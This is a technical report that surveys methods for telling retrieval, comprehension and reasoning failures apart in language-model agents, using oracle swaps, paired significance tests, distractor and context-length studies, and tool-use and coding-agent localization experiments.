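Another remedy is to check for a differential boost, as in reading research. Suppose an agent gets 150 questions wrong, 100 of them without finding the evidence and 50 after finding it. With the evidence supplied, it corrects 50 of the first group and 10 of the second. The 20% recovery in the second group can't come from better retrieval, because the agent had already found the evidence. If the other benefits of the swap help both groups equally, they also correct 20% of the first group, or 20 questions, leaving about 30 of its 50 recoveries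 due to the missing evidence.

Neither remedy shows whether the remaining errors come from comprehension or reasoning, which is why *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* compares four sets of inputs.

### Is the gain larger than chance?

Agents vary from run to run, so some answers will change even if the supplied documents make no difference. Since the agent answers the same questions before and after the swap, one can count how many answers changed in each direction. Suppose there are 300 questions:

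| | Right after the swap | Wrong after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the swap | 135 | 15 |
| Wrong before the swap | 60 | 90 |

The score rises from 150 to 195, a gain of 45 questions or 15 percentage points. If *b* is the number of answers that turned right, *c* the number that turned wrong and *n* the number of questions, then the gain and its 95% margin of error are

gain = (*b* − *c*) / *n* = (60 − 15) / 300 = 0.15

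margin = 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = 1.96 × √(75 − 6.75) / 300 ≈ 0.054

The gain is therefore 15 points, give or take about 5.4. Treating the two runs as tests on separate sets of 300 questions would give a margin of about 7.8 points. The paired comparison is more precise because it removes differences in difficulty between questions.

McNemar's test uses only the 75 answers that changed. If the swap made no difference, an answer would be as likely to turn wrong as to turn right, so one would expect about 37 or 38 of each. The test statistic is

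(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 45² / 75 = 27

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 27 less than once in a million.

The same arithmetic also works for comparing two agents. In Liu and Zhu's test, GLM was right and Kimi wrong on 109 questions, and the reverse was true on 68. GLM's lead is 4.9 points, with a margin of error of about 3.1 points and a McNemar statistic of 9.5.

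Even if the result is significant, retrieval may not have caused all 60 of the errors that the swap corrected. Random changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong tend to cancel out in the average gain, but they can still mislead someone trying to explain one particular error.

### Improving the search while the agent works

In *CoSearch*, Zeng, Collins and colleagues (2026) improved each set of search results while the agent was working, whereas supplying all the evidence at once skips the search. For every query, their search engine picked 50 passages, and the agent normally saw the top five. In the oracle condition, the software moved any of the 50 passages that contained the correct answer to the top. The agent then continued from the improved results, so its later reasoning and queries could improve too.

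Zeng and colleagues measured how much the words of each answer overlapped with those of the correct one, again on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score over seven sets of questions rose from 0.546 to 0.626 for an agent built on a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 0.440 to 0.558 for one with 3 billion. These gains are much smaller than those on BrowseComp-Plus, where the questions, the models and the help given to the agent were all different. Zeng and colleagues only reordered the passages that the agent's own query had returned. Reordering would not help an agent that searched for the birds of Uttarakhand if none of its 50 passages mentioned the mountain bluebird, but the agent would probably answer correctly if it received all the evidence at once.

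An oracle that reorders the search results measures how much a better ranking would help the agent with its existing way of searching. An oracle that supplies all the evidence also makes up for bad queries and for stopping the search too soon. Running both on the same agent and questions would give a rough idea of how much those last two problems hurt the agent's performance.

The reordering oracle is also imperfect. It doesn't promote a passage that helps with an intermediate step but never mentions the final answer. It works badly for yes-or-no questions, because a passage that contains the word "yes" need not be relevant. On one of the seven sets, a ranking model that Zeng and colleagues trained scored slightly higher than the oracle (0.587 versus 0.584).

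### Judging whether the retrieved text is enough

All these methods require the right answer or the right documents in advance. A company that wants to diagnose its own agent often has neither. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, instead ask whether the text the model received contains enough information to answer the question. They define the context as sufficient if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in it, whether or not that answer is correct.

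Text is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to determine which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

Joren and colleagues had the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro apply this definition, given instructions and one example. It agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases, compared with 81% for checking only whether the correct answer appeared in the text. With so few cases, the model's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. Even a small error rate can distort the count of a rare kind of failure. If 90 of 100 wrong answers came from insufficient text and 10 from sufficient text, a model that was right 93% of the time in both groups would attribute about 16 to sufficient text.

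The leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases where the text was insufficient. Those models are long out of date, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but a model can still guess correctly on a yes-or-no question or remember the one fact that the text leaves out. When a model gives a wrong answer from insufficient text, the missing information may therefore not be the whole explanation, since the model might have been able to fill the gap.

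The definition also counts a text as sufficient when it supports a plausible answer that a missing document would overturn. For example, the shop's agent read the returns policy but never opened the amendment. Because the policy gives a limit of 30 days, the rater would judge the text sufficient and suggest a utilization failure, although the agent had failed to retrieve the amendment. The rater can notice that something is missing only if the text leaves the question open.

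Liu and Zhu relied on a similar judgment when they tested four of their agents on 200 questions using the live web. Since nobody had marked the relevant pages, a language model judged whether the facts each agent had gathered were enough to answer the question. By this measure, 68% to 88% of the errors were retrieval gaps, a larger share than in the fixed collection. This may be because the web is harder to search, but the two tests also used different rules for what counts as enough evidence.

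### Testing components in combination

Another approach is to try several versions of each component in every combination. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, did this for agents that answer questions about long conversations from stored notes. They compared three ways of storing the conversations with three ways of searching the notes. GPT-5-mini answered the same 1,540 questions under all nine combinations:

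| What the agent stored | Search by meaning | Search by keyword (BM25) | Both, reranked by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 77.9% | 59.2% | 81.1% |
| Extracted facts | 72.2% | 49.4% | 77.3% |
| Summaries | 70.1% | 62.7% | 73.3% |

Averaged over the three kinds of notes, accuracy ranges from 57.1% with keyword search to 77.2% with the combined method, a spread of 20 points. Yuan, Su and Yao conclude that the search method matters much more than the form of storage, which they say changes accuracy by only 3 to 8 points. In their table, however, the best and worst forms of storage differ by 7.8 points in two of the columns and by 13.3 points under keyword search.

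A grid can reveal combinations that work unusually well or badly together. Switching from original text to summaries lowers accuracy by 7.8 points when the agent searches by meaning but raises it by 3.5 points when it searches by keyword. Someone who tested summaries with only one search method would draw the wrong conclusion about the other. For the same reason, the order of replacing two components can change how much each replacement seems to help.

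The study also sorted the wrong answers by cause. With the original text stored, moving from keyword search to the combined method cut retrieval failures from 35.3% to 11.4% of all questions. Utilization failures rose slightly, from 5.1% to 6.2%, because more questions got past retrieval and could fail afterward. Among the questions without a retrieval failure, the rate of utilization failures fell a little, from 7.9% to 7.0%, so the overall rise doesn't mean that the model got worse at using its notes.

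"Retrieval failure" here includes cases where the agent's notes never contained the necessary detail, perhaps because a summary left it out. A better search engine could not fix those cases. Comparing forms of storage under the same search method roughly shows how much information the notes lose. A fuller test would also give the model the relevant part of the original conversation, to show how well it could perform when no information is missing.

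The results of a grid also depend heavily on which options the researchers include. Much of the 20-point effect of search comes from keyword search, which did badly with all three kinds of notes. Without keyword search, the two remaining search methods differ by only 3.8 points on average, while the best and worst forms of storage differ by 7.8. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of search engine. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 by 42 points when both used BM25 and by 33 when both used the neural search engine. Switching from BM25 to the neural engine raised GPT-5's score by 14 points and Sonnet 4's by 22.

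## With the evidence in hand, how can comprehension be told apart from reasoning?

Many studies don't separate misreading from bad reasoning when an agent has the right documents in its prompt but answers wrongly. *RAGExplorer* (2026), a tool for diagnosing RAG systems, labels a failure "Not Extracted" if the model had all the required evidence, whether it overlooked that evidence or drew the wrong conclusion from it. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) found that in 87.3% of wrong answers to multi-step science questions, the correct evidence had reached the model. In some of these cases the model named the wrong entity from the text, which could be a misreading or a reasoning error.

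One way to separate comprehension from reasoning is to do the oracle swap one stage later, by giving the model the facts it should have extracted instead of the documents. The model then only has to reason from those facts, so if it answers correctly, comprehension was probably the problem.

### Supplying the facts instead of the documents

*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* uses this method in a test called DeR², from ByteDance and the research community M-A-P. Doctoral students took theoretical papers from 2023 to 2025 and turned the main result of each into a question. For each question they listed the concepts needed to solve it, such as theorems and formulas, and collected an average of 6.5 documents. Some of the documents contain the concepts, the others are distractors, and none gives the answer. Fourteen models, most of them from 2025, answered the questions under four conditions:

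| What the model received | Average score | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 55.9 | 65.8 | 64.2 |
| Question and list of concepts | 75.4 | 83.8 | 80.9 |
| Question and relevant documents | 62.9 | 71.4 | 68.3 |
| Question, relevant documents and distractors | 51.2 | 71.1 | 53.7 |

Subtracting the averages divides the lost points into three parts:

100 − 75.4 = 24.6 points lost even with the concepts supplied

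75.4 − 62.9 = 12.5 points lost when the model has to extract the concepts from documents

62.9 − 51.2 = 11.7 points lost when distractors are added

GPT-5.2 beats Gemini 3 Pro by 17.4 points when both have the full set of documents, but by only 2.9 when both are given the concepts, so little of the gap comes from reasoning. Having to extract the concepts lowers the two models' scores by almost the same amount (12.4 and 12.6 points). Most of the gap comes from distractors, which lower Gemini's score by 14.6 points and GPT-5.2's by only 0.3. Filtering Gemini's documents would therefore do more to improve its results than working on its reasoning.

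The paper's "retrieval loss" is the extraction loss, which is mostly a failure of comprehension. Elsewhere, the paper uses the same name for the extraction and distractor losses combined.

### Do the three losses match the three stages?

Some of the extraction loss may be retrieval failure. In the two document conditions, models opened the files one at a time with a tool, so a model could stop before it had opened them all. The software also cut long texts to 30,000 characters by removing the middle, and a model can't extract a concept from text it never received. In one run, Gemini 3 Pro noted in its reasoning that this cut had removed a derivation from the file. However, the model also ignored a condition in the question, so the missing text may not have caused its error.

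The instructions differed too. The prompt used with documents included instructions not to guess and to answer only once confident, but the other two prompts did not. A cautious model might therefore score lower with documents for reasons unrelated to how well it read them.

A list of concepts can also reduce the reasoning a model has to do. One question is how long a certain algorithm takes to learn part of a neural network. Its six concepts describe the algorithm's main steps in order, from a rough first estimate to a final brute-force search. A model that gets this list doesn't have to work out which ideas matter or how they fit together. Some of the 12.5 points may therefore reflect the difficulty of planning a solution rather than of understanding the documents.

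The remaining 24.6 points aren't all due to reasoning either, because a model can misunderstand the list. In one case, DeepSeek-V3.1 had to count the equations that a method from algebraic geometry produces for three given permutations. The list described how to build the equations, but the model made up a simpler rule, added 2, 1 and 1, and answered 4 instead of 7. The final answer doesn't show whether the model failed to understand the method or understood it and took a shortcut.

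The researchers also had a language model compare the concepts each model used in its reasoning with the concepts on the list. The five models used 69% of the necessary concepts when they had the list, but 28% both with the relevant documents and with no documents. This suggests that the models took few new concepts from the documents. The comparison probably favors the list, though, because a model that has just read a concept's description is likely to repeat its wording.

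The researchers chose questions in a way that guaranteed some errors in the concept condition. They tried each question three times on a model such as DeepSeek-R1, with the concepts supplied, and wanted at least one right answer and at least one wrong one. If the model was right all three times, they usually made the question harder or discarded it. The 24.6 points therefore don't measure how often models fail at reasoning in ordinary use. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all answered the same questions.

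### How much did the models already know?

The researchers also tried to exclude questions that models could answer from memory. They kept a question only if the screening model got it wrong three times without the concepts. Yet the 14 models they later tested scored 55.9 on average with no help.

This may be because a newer model saw the source paper during training, or can work out a theoretical result without it. The grading was also lenient. The grader could award a quarter, half or three quarters of a point, and was told to consider the quality of the reasoning. An average of 55.9 therefore doesn't mean that models got 55.9% of the questions completely right.

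The high starting score makes the losses harder to interpret. Suppose for simplicity that a model gets 55.9 of 100 questions right without help and still gets them right under every other condition. Only the other 44.1 questions would then test whether it can use what it receives. It would get 19.5 of these right (44%) when given the concepts, but only 7 (16%) when given the relevant documents. The extraction loss would therefore be 28 percentage points on these questions, compared with 12.5 on all 100.

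But 12 of the 14 models scored lower with the full set of documents than with none, so they lost some answers they could reach on their own. The paper suggests that the documents led models to abandon a workable line of reasoning without replacing it with a sound one. Some of the extraction loss could have the same cause, in which case the simple calculation would overstate how badly models read. To find out, one would have to go question by question and recompute the losses for those a model can't answer without documents.

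Screening also becomes less effective over time. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MuSiQue, a 2021 question set that models were not supposed to be able to answer without the accompanying text. Llama 3.3 70B now scores over 26 out of 100 on it without documents.

### Invented worlds and altered facts

A more lasting solution is to write documents about things that don't exist. Gu and colleagues used facts from Wikidata, a public database, to produce two matching collections of more than 6,000 documents each, one with real names and the other with invented ones. Toronto becomes Metrovale, for example, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. A question about the city where Ryan Reynolds was born becomes one about Derek Veylan's birthplace. Answering it takes the same steps, but the model can't rely on memory.

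Gu and colleagues first tested six models without documents. The models scored about 20 out of 100 in the real world and almost 0 in the invented one, so the renaming had largely stopped them from answering from memory. When given ten documents per question, including all the necessary ones, the models did as well in the invented world as in the real one, or better. Memory therefore gave them no overall advantage once they had the evidence, and it may sometimes have distracted them from the text.

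Invented names are less suitable for testing a whole agent because they also affect its searches. The search system found fewer of the right documents in the invented world, so an agent that does worse there may be reasoning less well without its memory to help, or it may be searching less well. Supplying the documents avoids this problem.

Inventing a theorem is also harder than inventing a city. Gu and colleagues suggest changing the notation in mathematical tasks, but a model that knows a theorem might recognize it in any notation. Such recognition would be a problem for DeR², whose questions are about theory.

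Another option is to keep the real names and alter a fact. If a document says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a model that answers "Paris" is probably relying on memory. This shows where the answer came from, but it's a poor test of comprehension. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) points out that a model may understand a text and still give the answer it remembers. The paper recommends invented entities because memory neither supports nor contradicts claims about them. For example, "Bigos is a stew" becomes "Zorg is a stew".

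These controls matter because systems can often answer without evidence. In a medical question-answering system that *RAG-X* (2026) examined, 33.9% of responses looked correct although the search had missed the answer. Only 8.5% failed to use an answer that the search had found. If some questions with good search results were also answerable from memory, the system may have failed to use the evidence more often than the 8.5% suggests.

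### Are distractors harmful, or just long?

DeR²'s distractors add text as well as confusion, so the 11.7-point loss could be due to either. An experimenter can separate the two by keeping the amount of text the same and changing its content.

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, gave two small models 20 short excerpts, one of which contained the answer. In the hard condition, the other 19 were the excerpts that the BM25 search engine ranked highest for the question. In the easier condition, they replaced 15 of those 19 with excerpts that ranked much lower, while keeping the prompt about the same length.

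| Model | Answer excerpt only | With 19 hard distractors | With 4 hard and 15 easier distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5% | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5% | 22.0% | 26.5% |

For Phi-2, the replacement recovered 6 of the 28 points lost, so the distractors' similarity to the question explains part of the loss. The other 22 points could be due to the four hard distractors that remained or to the number of excerpts. Qwen's gain of 4.5 points in exactly correct answers could be due to chance, but its gain was clearer, at 9 points, when any response containing the correct answer was counted. The gain in exactly correct answers disappeared when the excerpts were 80 words long instead of 50.

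Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found a much larger contrast with a simpler task. Each prompt contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and asked for the code. Liu surrounded the statement either with neutral text, such as random words or one repeated sentence, or with similar statements about the codes of other things. With 32,000 tokens of neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered at least 96% of questions correctly. With similar statements, its accuracy fell to 11–21% for prompts of 8,000 tokens or more.

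But these figures are better evidence about conflicting sources than about distractors in general, because some of the similar statements gave a different code for the river. In prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens, five small models were right 97% to 100% of the time when no statement contradicted the correct one, and 25% to 52% of the time when at least one did. Statements about other things did almost no harm. Nothing in the prompt indicates which code is right, so a model that picks the "wrong" one hasn't necessarily misread anything. Joren and colleagues would call such text insufficient because it is contradictory.

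### Does length alone hurt?

In Liu's test, the models only had to find a number and copy it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether extra text also affects what a model does with the information it finds. They took short problems in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, then inserted unrelated essays between the information and the question. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the problem word for word.

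With the prompt extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, about as many as when the prompt was short, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. The longer prompt seems to have made the model worse at using information it could still find.

Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank space, and then with masked text, to rule out distraction by the essays. Masking keeps the distance between the information and the question but stops the model from attending to anything in between. Scores still fell. On a task of adding three numbers from a list of 50, Llama's score dropped from 97% with no added text to 47% with 30,000 masked tokens. Blank space affected larger models less. On school mathematics problems with 30,000 blanks, GPT-4o lost 7 points, while Gemini 2.0 gained about 6.

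Liu disputes that masking is a fair test of length because it creates a long gap between two pieces of visible text, which models don't encounter in training. In Liu's code-finding task, masking 32,000 tokens of neutral text lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 46 points, while leaving the same text visible didn't lower it at all. Blank space is unusual too. On the multiple-choice test that Du and colleagues used, Qwen scored 59.1% with no added text, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space.

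The results with essays are therefore the most relevant to agents, whose prompts contain ordinary text. They don't contradict Liu's results. In both studies, small models could usually still find a fact among thousands of unrelated words, but in Du and colleagues' study they became worse at solving problems with it. It remains unclear whether they became worse because the prompts were longer or because the essays were distracting. Most of the models were small or dated from 2024, so the effects may differ in size for current agents.

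### Questions that need almost no reasoning

If a question asks only for a fact that the passage states, a wrong answer is probably a failure of comprehension. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) gave four small models 756 questions, each with a passage containing the answer. Pandey first asked the questions without any passage, to separate the questions each model could already answer from those it couldn't.

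The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had got wrong alone when it was given the passage. The smallest model answered none of the questions it had got wrong alone. The passages also did harm, because the largest model got 41.6% of the questions it had answered correctly alone wrong once it had the passage.

Pandey sorted the errors by type. Of the largest model's errors, 61% were answers unrelated to the passage and 24% were refusals, such as saying that the text didn't give the answer. A less common error was picking the wrong name. When asked who directed *Schindler's List*, a 3-billion-parameter model answered "Liam Neeson", one of the film's actors.

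The models probably weren't quite as bad as this suggests. Pandey chose passages by looking for the words of the answer, so a passage might mention Andrew Lloyd Webber without saying that he wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*. A model that refused to answer from such a passage would be right. Half of the original questions came from HotpotQA, where answering requires combining several facts, and one passage may not contain them all. The grading also required an exact match, so "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was selected as the capital in 1908" counted as wrong. Allowing for such answers raises the 14.6% to about 21%.

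A fuller version of this method would ask both direct questions and questions that need several steps of reasoning about the same text. *CARE-RAG* (2025) does something similar with clinical guidelines. It varies the quality of the text (right, noisy or wrong) and the amount of reasoning each question needs (none, a little or a lot). If a model fails only on the questions that need several steps, it can read the text and the problem is more likely to be reasoning. If it also fails on the direct questions, there's little point in testing its reasoning until it can read the text.

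### Asking the sub-questions separately

An experimenter can also split a difficult question into parts. In the headphone example, the experimenter could ask the agent three questions about the same documents: What is the return limit for electronics? How many days have passed since delivery? Can the customer return the headphones? If the agent answers the first two with 21 days and 27 days but still says the customer can return the headphones, it has the facts but has failed to combine them.

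Models often fail this way when they answer from memory. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the "compositionality gap", a term from Press and colleagues (2022), as the share of cases in which a model gets both steps right separately but the combined question wrong. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 two-step questions. The models answered 19 or 20 of the individual steps correctly but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions. A typical error was to stop after one step, for example answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

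In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models could identify a person's friend and give the friend's birthday, but for one group of people they almost always failed when asked for "the birthday of X's friend". *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes studies of models' internal activity that suggest one reason: a model often recalls the linking fact correctly in its earlier layers, but the later layers don't use it.

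These experiments concern facts that models remember. Sub-questions about documents have another problem, because they tell the model what to look for. An agent that skimmed past the 21-day rule may well find it when someone asks for the return limit on electronics. The experimenter would then wrongly conclude that the agent had read the rule but reasoned badly. Du and colleagues' recitation test has the same weakness. It shows that a model can find the information when asked, but not that it did so while solving the problem.

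Dividing the question also removes some of the reasoning, since the agent no longer has to realize that it needs both a limit and a date. In the test of 20 two-step questions, just rephrasing the combined question raised one model's score from 12 to 14, so a small gap between scores on the parts and on the combined question may be due to wording.

### Removing passages one at a time

One test is to remove a passage and see whether the model's answer changes. If it does, the answer depended on that passage. If it doesn't, the model may have ignored the passage, or the same fact may appear somewhere else.

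In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied how often long documents with charts and tables repeat a fact needed to answer a question. In one report, the share of voters who thought an election had more mudslinging than usual appears four times, in two charts and two sentences. For 19.5% of 154 questions about such documents, the document contained at least one extra copy of a necessary fact. In a larger sample, this was true of 54% of questions about financial reports.

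Yuan and colleagues then tested four models on questions whose facts appeared more than once. Hiding the passage that annotators had marked as the evidence often made no difference. GPT-6.1 Sol kept 93.8% of its correct answers when they hid only that passage, but 53.1% when they hid every copy they had found. Across the four models, 41% to 56% of correct answers survived the first test but not the second. Removing only the marked passage would have wrongly suggested that these answers didn't depend on the fact. The samples were small (25 to 32 correct answers per model), but the effect was large for all four.

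Removing every copy of a fact shows whether the answer depends on it, but not which copy the model read. ContextCite, which removes many random combinations of passages and estimates how much each passage matters, doesn't show this either. When a fact appeared more than once, the copies shared the credit, so the marked passage received only about a third of the credit it received as the only source. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Koopman, 2026) cites a related finding that repeating a passage word for word changes which source a model credits without significantly changing how often it is right.

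Some answers also change for reasons unrelated to the fact. In Yuan and colleagues' test, hiding random lines of the same total area changed 3.7% to 10.1% of the answers. For comparison, an experimenter should therefore also remove an irrelevant passage of the same size.

### Changing a fact instead of removing it

Even when a fact appears only once, removing it may not reveal what kind of mistake a model made. Suppose three shop agents have all opened the amendment. One skims past the 21-day rule, another thinks it applies to repairs, and a third understands it but counts 17 days instead of 27. All three wrongly tell the customer that she can return the headphones. The table shows what each would tell her after a change to its input:

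| Change | Skimmed past the rule | Thought it applied to repairs | Counted 17 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remove the amendment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change "21 days" to "10 days" in the amendment | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Add "Electronics have a 21-day return limit" | **No** | **No** | Yes |
| Add "27 days have passed since delivery" | Yes | Yes | **No** |

If the amendment is removed, all three agents use the 30-day limit and still say yes. Changing the limit to 10 days separates the agent that miscounted from the other two. It now compares 17 days with 10 and says no, which shows that it was using the rule, while the other two still say yes.

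The change has to be large enough to alter the answer of an agent that uses the fact. If the amendment said 20 days instead of 21, all three agents would still say yes, even though one of them is using the rule, so their answers wouldn't show which one.

None of these changes shows whether the agent skimmed past the rule or misunderstood it, although it may need a shorter document if it skimmed and clearer wording if it misunderstood. The agent's written reasoning may help. If it mentions a 21-day limit for repairs, the agent saw the rule and misunderstood it.

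### When has a model read a fact but not used it?

Showing that the model understood a fact but didn't use it takes two pieces of evidence. First, the model had the fact right during the run itself, for instance because it stated the fact correctly in its reasoning before answering. Second, the answer stays the same even when the fact is changed enough that the conclusion should change.

Du and colleagues give a clear example of a model that states a fact and then fails to use it. The problem says that *x*₁ = 100, *x*₂ = *x*₁ and *x*₃ = *x*₂ + 46, and asks for *x*₃. With 25,000 spaces inserted before the question, the model wrote that *x*₂ equals 100. Three lines later it wrote that it could not find *x*₃ because it did not have the value of *x*₂. This is a reasoning failure, because the model had already worked out the value of *x*₂.

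Written reasoning isn't always this revealing. A model can use a fact without mentioning it, or mention one that has no effect on its answer, so it also helps to change the fact and see whether the answer changes. Reciting a fact doesn't prove that the model understood it. The agent that thought the 21 days applied to repairs could have copied out the amendment perfectly. It's better to look for a statement that applies the fact to the case, such as "the headphones had to come back within 21 days".

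Another method is to have the model recite the relevant information from a long prompt, then solve the problem from the recitation alone. Du and colleagues tried this with Mistral 7B on school mathematics problems. With about 26,000 tokens of added text, the procedure raised its score from 35.5% to 66.7%. Mistral could therefore find the information and often solve the problem, but it did much worse when it had to do both in one long prompt. With no added text, the procedure raised its score by only 5.6 points, so most of the 31-point gain came from removing the long prompt rather than from the extra step of reciting.

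## How are errors divided when the tool is not a search engine?

An agent that queries a database, edits a program or clicks through a website can fail in the same three ways as one that searches documents. Obtaining information now includes choosing the right tool and filling in its arguments, the inputs a tool needs, such as an order number. The table gives an example of each failure:

| Tool | Retrieval failure | Comprehension failure | Reasoning failure |
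|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Asks for the dispatch date instead of the delivery date | Reads 03/04 as 3 April when the shop means 4 March | Has the right dates but miscounts the days |
| Programming interface (API) | Enters the wrong order number | Takes a sponsored product for a search result | Cancels an order the customer wanted to exchange |
| Code repository | Never opens the file with the bug | Misreads an error message | Understands the bug but writes a fix that doesn't work |
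| Screen | Never opens the menu with the needed option | Takes a disabled button for an active one | Reads the screen correctly but chooses the wrong button |

The tool itself is a fourth source of error. If a shop's database returns another customer's delivery date, an agent can read and reason correctly and still give the wrong answer.

### Choosing a tool and filling in its arguments

*PluginEval* (2026) separates wrong-tool errors from wrong-argument errors by comparing the agent's calls with a list of correct calls. It matches tool names first, then compares arguments only for tools that appear on both lists, so a wrong tool is never also counted as an argument error. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) similarly traces a failed call to the earliest stage that went wrong.

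Both follow the same rule as Newman's interview in mathematics and share its drawback, which is that an earlier error can hide a later one. An agent that chose the wrong tool might also have given the right tool the wrong arguments. An experimenter can check this by naming the right tool and letting the agent supply the arguments.

An agent that uses a database usually has to write a query in SQL. *PV-SQL* (2026) distinguishes agents that misunderstand the database, for example by assuming the wrong format for its values, from those that misunderstand the question. A third group understands both but writes a faulty query.

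One possible swap is to give the agent an expert's notes on what the database contains. If the agent then writes a correct query, its original error was probably caused by misunderstanding the database. But *DIVER* (2026) found that the expert notes in BIRD, a set of database questions, overlap heavily with the correct queries. An agent could copy part of the query from such notes without understanding the database any better. Notes that describe every column, not just the ones the query needs, would reveal less of the query.

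### Reading what a tool returns

Many tools return JSON, a text format that arranges information under nested labels. A response can run to thousands of lines when the agent needs only one. In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models real responses from services such as hotel booking and asked 1,298 questions about them. Each model had the whole response, so none of its errors were retrieval failures. The highest accuracy was about 77%.

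Some questions asked for a single value, while others required the model to filter or combine many entries. Kate and colleagues also had the models write a short program to extract the answer instead of reading it directly. This corrected GPT-4o's answers to 40% of the questions that required combining entries and spoiled only 2%. GPT-4o must have understood the layout of those responses well enough to write a working program, so its original errors probably arose in collecting or combining the values. On questions about a single value, writing a program corrected 1% of its answers and spoiled 14%.

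As with documents, a researcher can test comprehension by replacing the tool's raw response with the field the agent needs, such as "Delivered: 3 March". *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) describes a practical version where a model writes code to extract the answer and only the result reaches the agent. In an experiment, the researcher should choose the field, because the model might extract the wrong one.

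This swap also makes the prompt much shorter. When Kate and colleagues lengthened the responses from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, GPT-4o's score fell by 7% and Mistral Large's by 91%. A fair comparison would therefore include a short response that keeps the confusing fields, such as the order and dispatch dates.

*Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) supplied correct calculations to two models solving school mathematics problems. The share of failures due to errors in using a tool's output then rose from 0.9% to 65.6% for the smaller model and from 2.8% to 73.9% for the larger one.

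The disappearance of other errors doesn't seem to fully explain why the remaining kinds make up a larger share after the swap. Suppose the smaller model originally made 100 errors. About 75 were of kinds that a correct calculation eliminates, and 23.5 were of a kind that it doesn't affect. Those 23.5 made up 34.1% of the errors after the swap, so if their number didn't change, about 69 errors were left. About 45 of these were errors in using the tool's output, compared with 1 before. Most of the calculation errors were therefore replaced by another error rather than a right answer.

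An agent can also read a result correctly and misuse it later. In an example from *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026), a recipe search returned both matching recipes and sponsored ones. The agent showed the user only the matching recipes but used the sponsored ones in its next calls. *FAMA* (2026) uses the label "incorrect retrieval" for agents that fail to extract information from an earlier tool response, which is a comprehension failure in this report's terms.

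### Telling a coding agent where the bug is

Before a coding agent can repair a bug, it has to find the right place in a repository that may contain thousands of files, a step researchers call localization. In an oracle swap, they tell the agent which files, functions or lines the developers changed, and count how many more repairs succeed.

Al Awad and Ivanov (2026), in *Loc2Repair*, gave three models the same 500 repair tasks with and without the names of the correct files as hints. The agents could still look elsewhere. With the names, the share of successful repairs rose from 44.7% to 52.4%. Across the 1,500 pairs of runs, 230 failures became successes and 114 successes became failures.

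Supplying the correct files therefore turned at most 28% of the 830 original failures into successes. Some of these would have succeeded on a second try anyway, just as 17% of the original successes failed the second time. Even with the correct files, each model failed to repair 196 to 267 of the 500 bugs.

In *ORACLE-SWE*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared five kinds of help. For bug fixes, the success rates were:

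| What the agent received | Successful repairs |
|---|---|
| No extra help | 23.2% |
| Tests of features that already worked | 29.2% |
| The exact place to edit | 37.1% |
| The functions that the correct repair calls | 37.7% |
| The chain of calls leading to the bug | 39.8% |
| Tests that the repaired program must pass | 67.3% |

Giving the agent the exact location helped, but giving it tests of the repair helped three times as much. Li and colleagues attribute this to vague bug reports, which leave the agent to guess what the repaired program should do. When they replaced the tests with a plain-language summary of the requirements, the benefit fell by only 4%.

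Agents repaired at least 97% of the bugs when they had all five kinds of help. This is weak evidence about their reasoning, because the help included the lines to edit and the function calls to put there, which are a large part of the solution.

Checking where an agent looked is no substitute for the swap, because correcting the location may not be enough to fix the repair. *RGFL* (2026) examined 209 failed repairs and found the wrong file in 13%, the wrong function or similar unit in 53% and the wrong line in 84%. But in 70 cases with the right file and the wrong unit, supplying the right unit still didn't produce a successful repair. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out that two correct repairs may change different files, so a different location isn't always a mistake.

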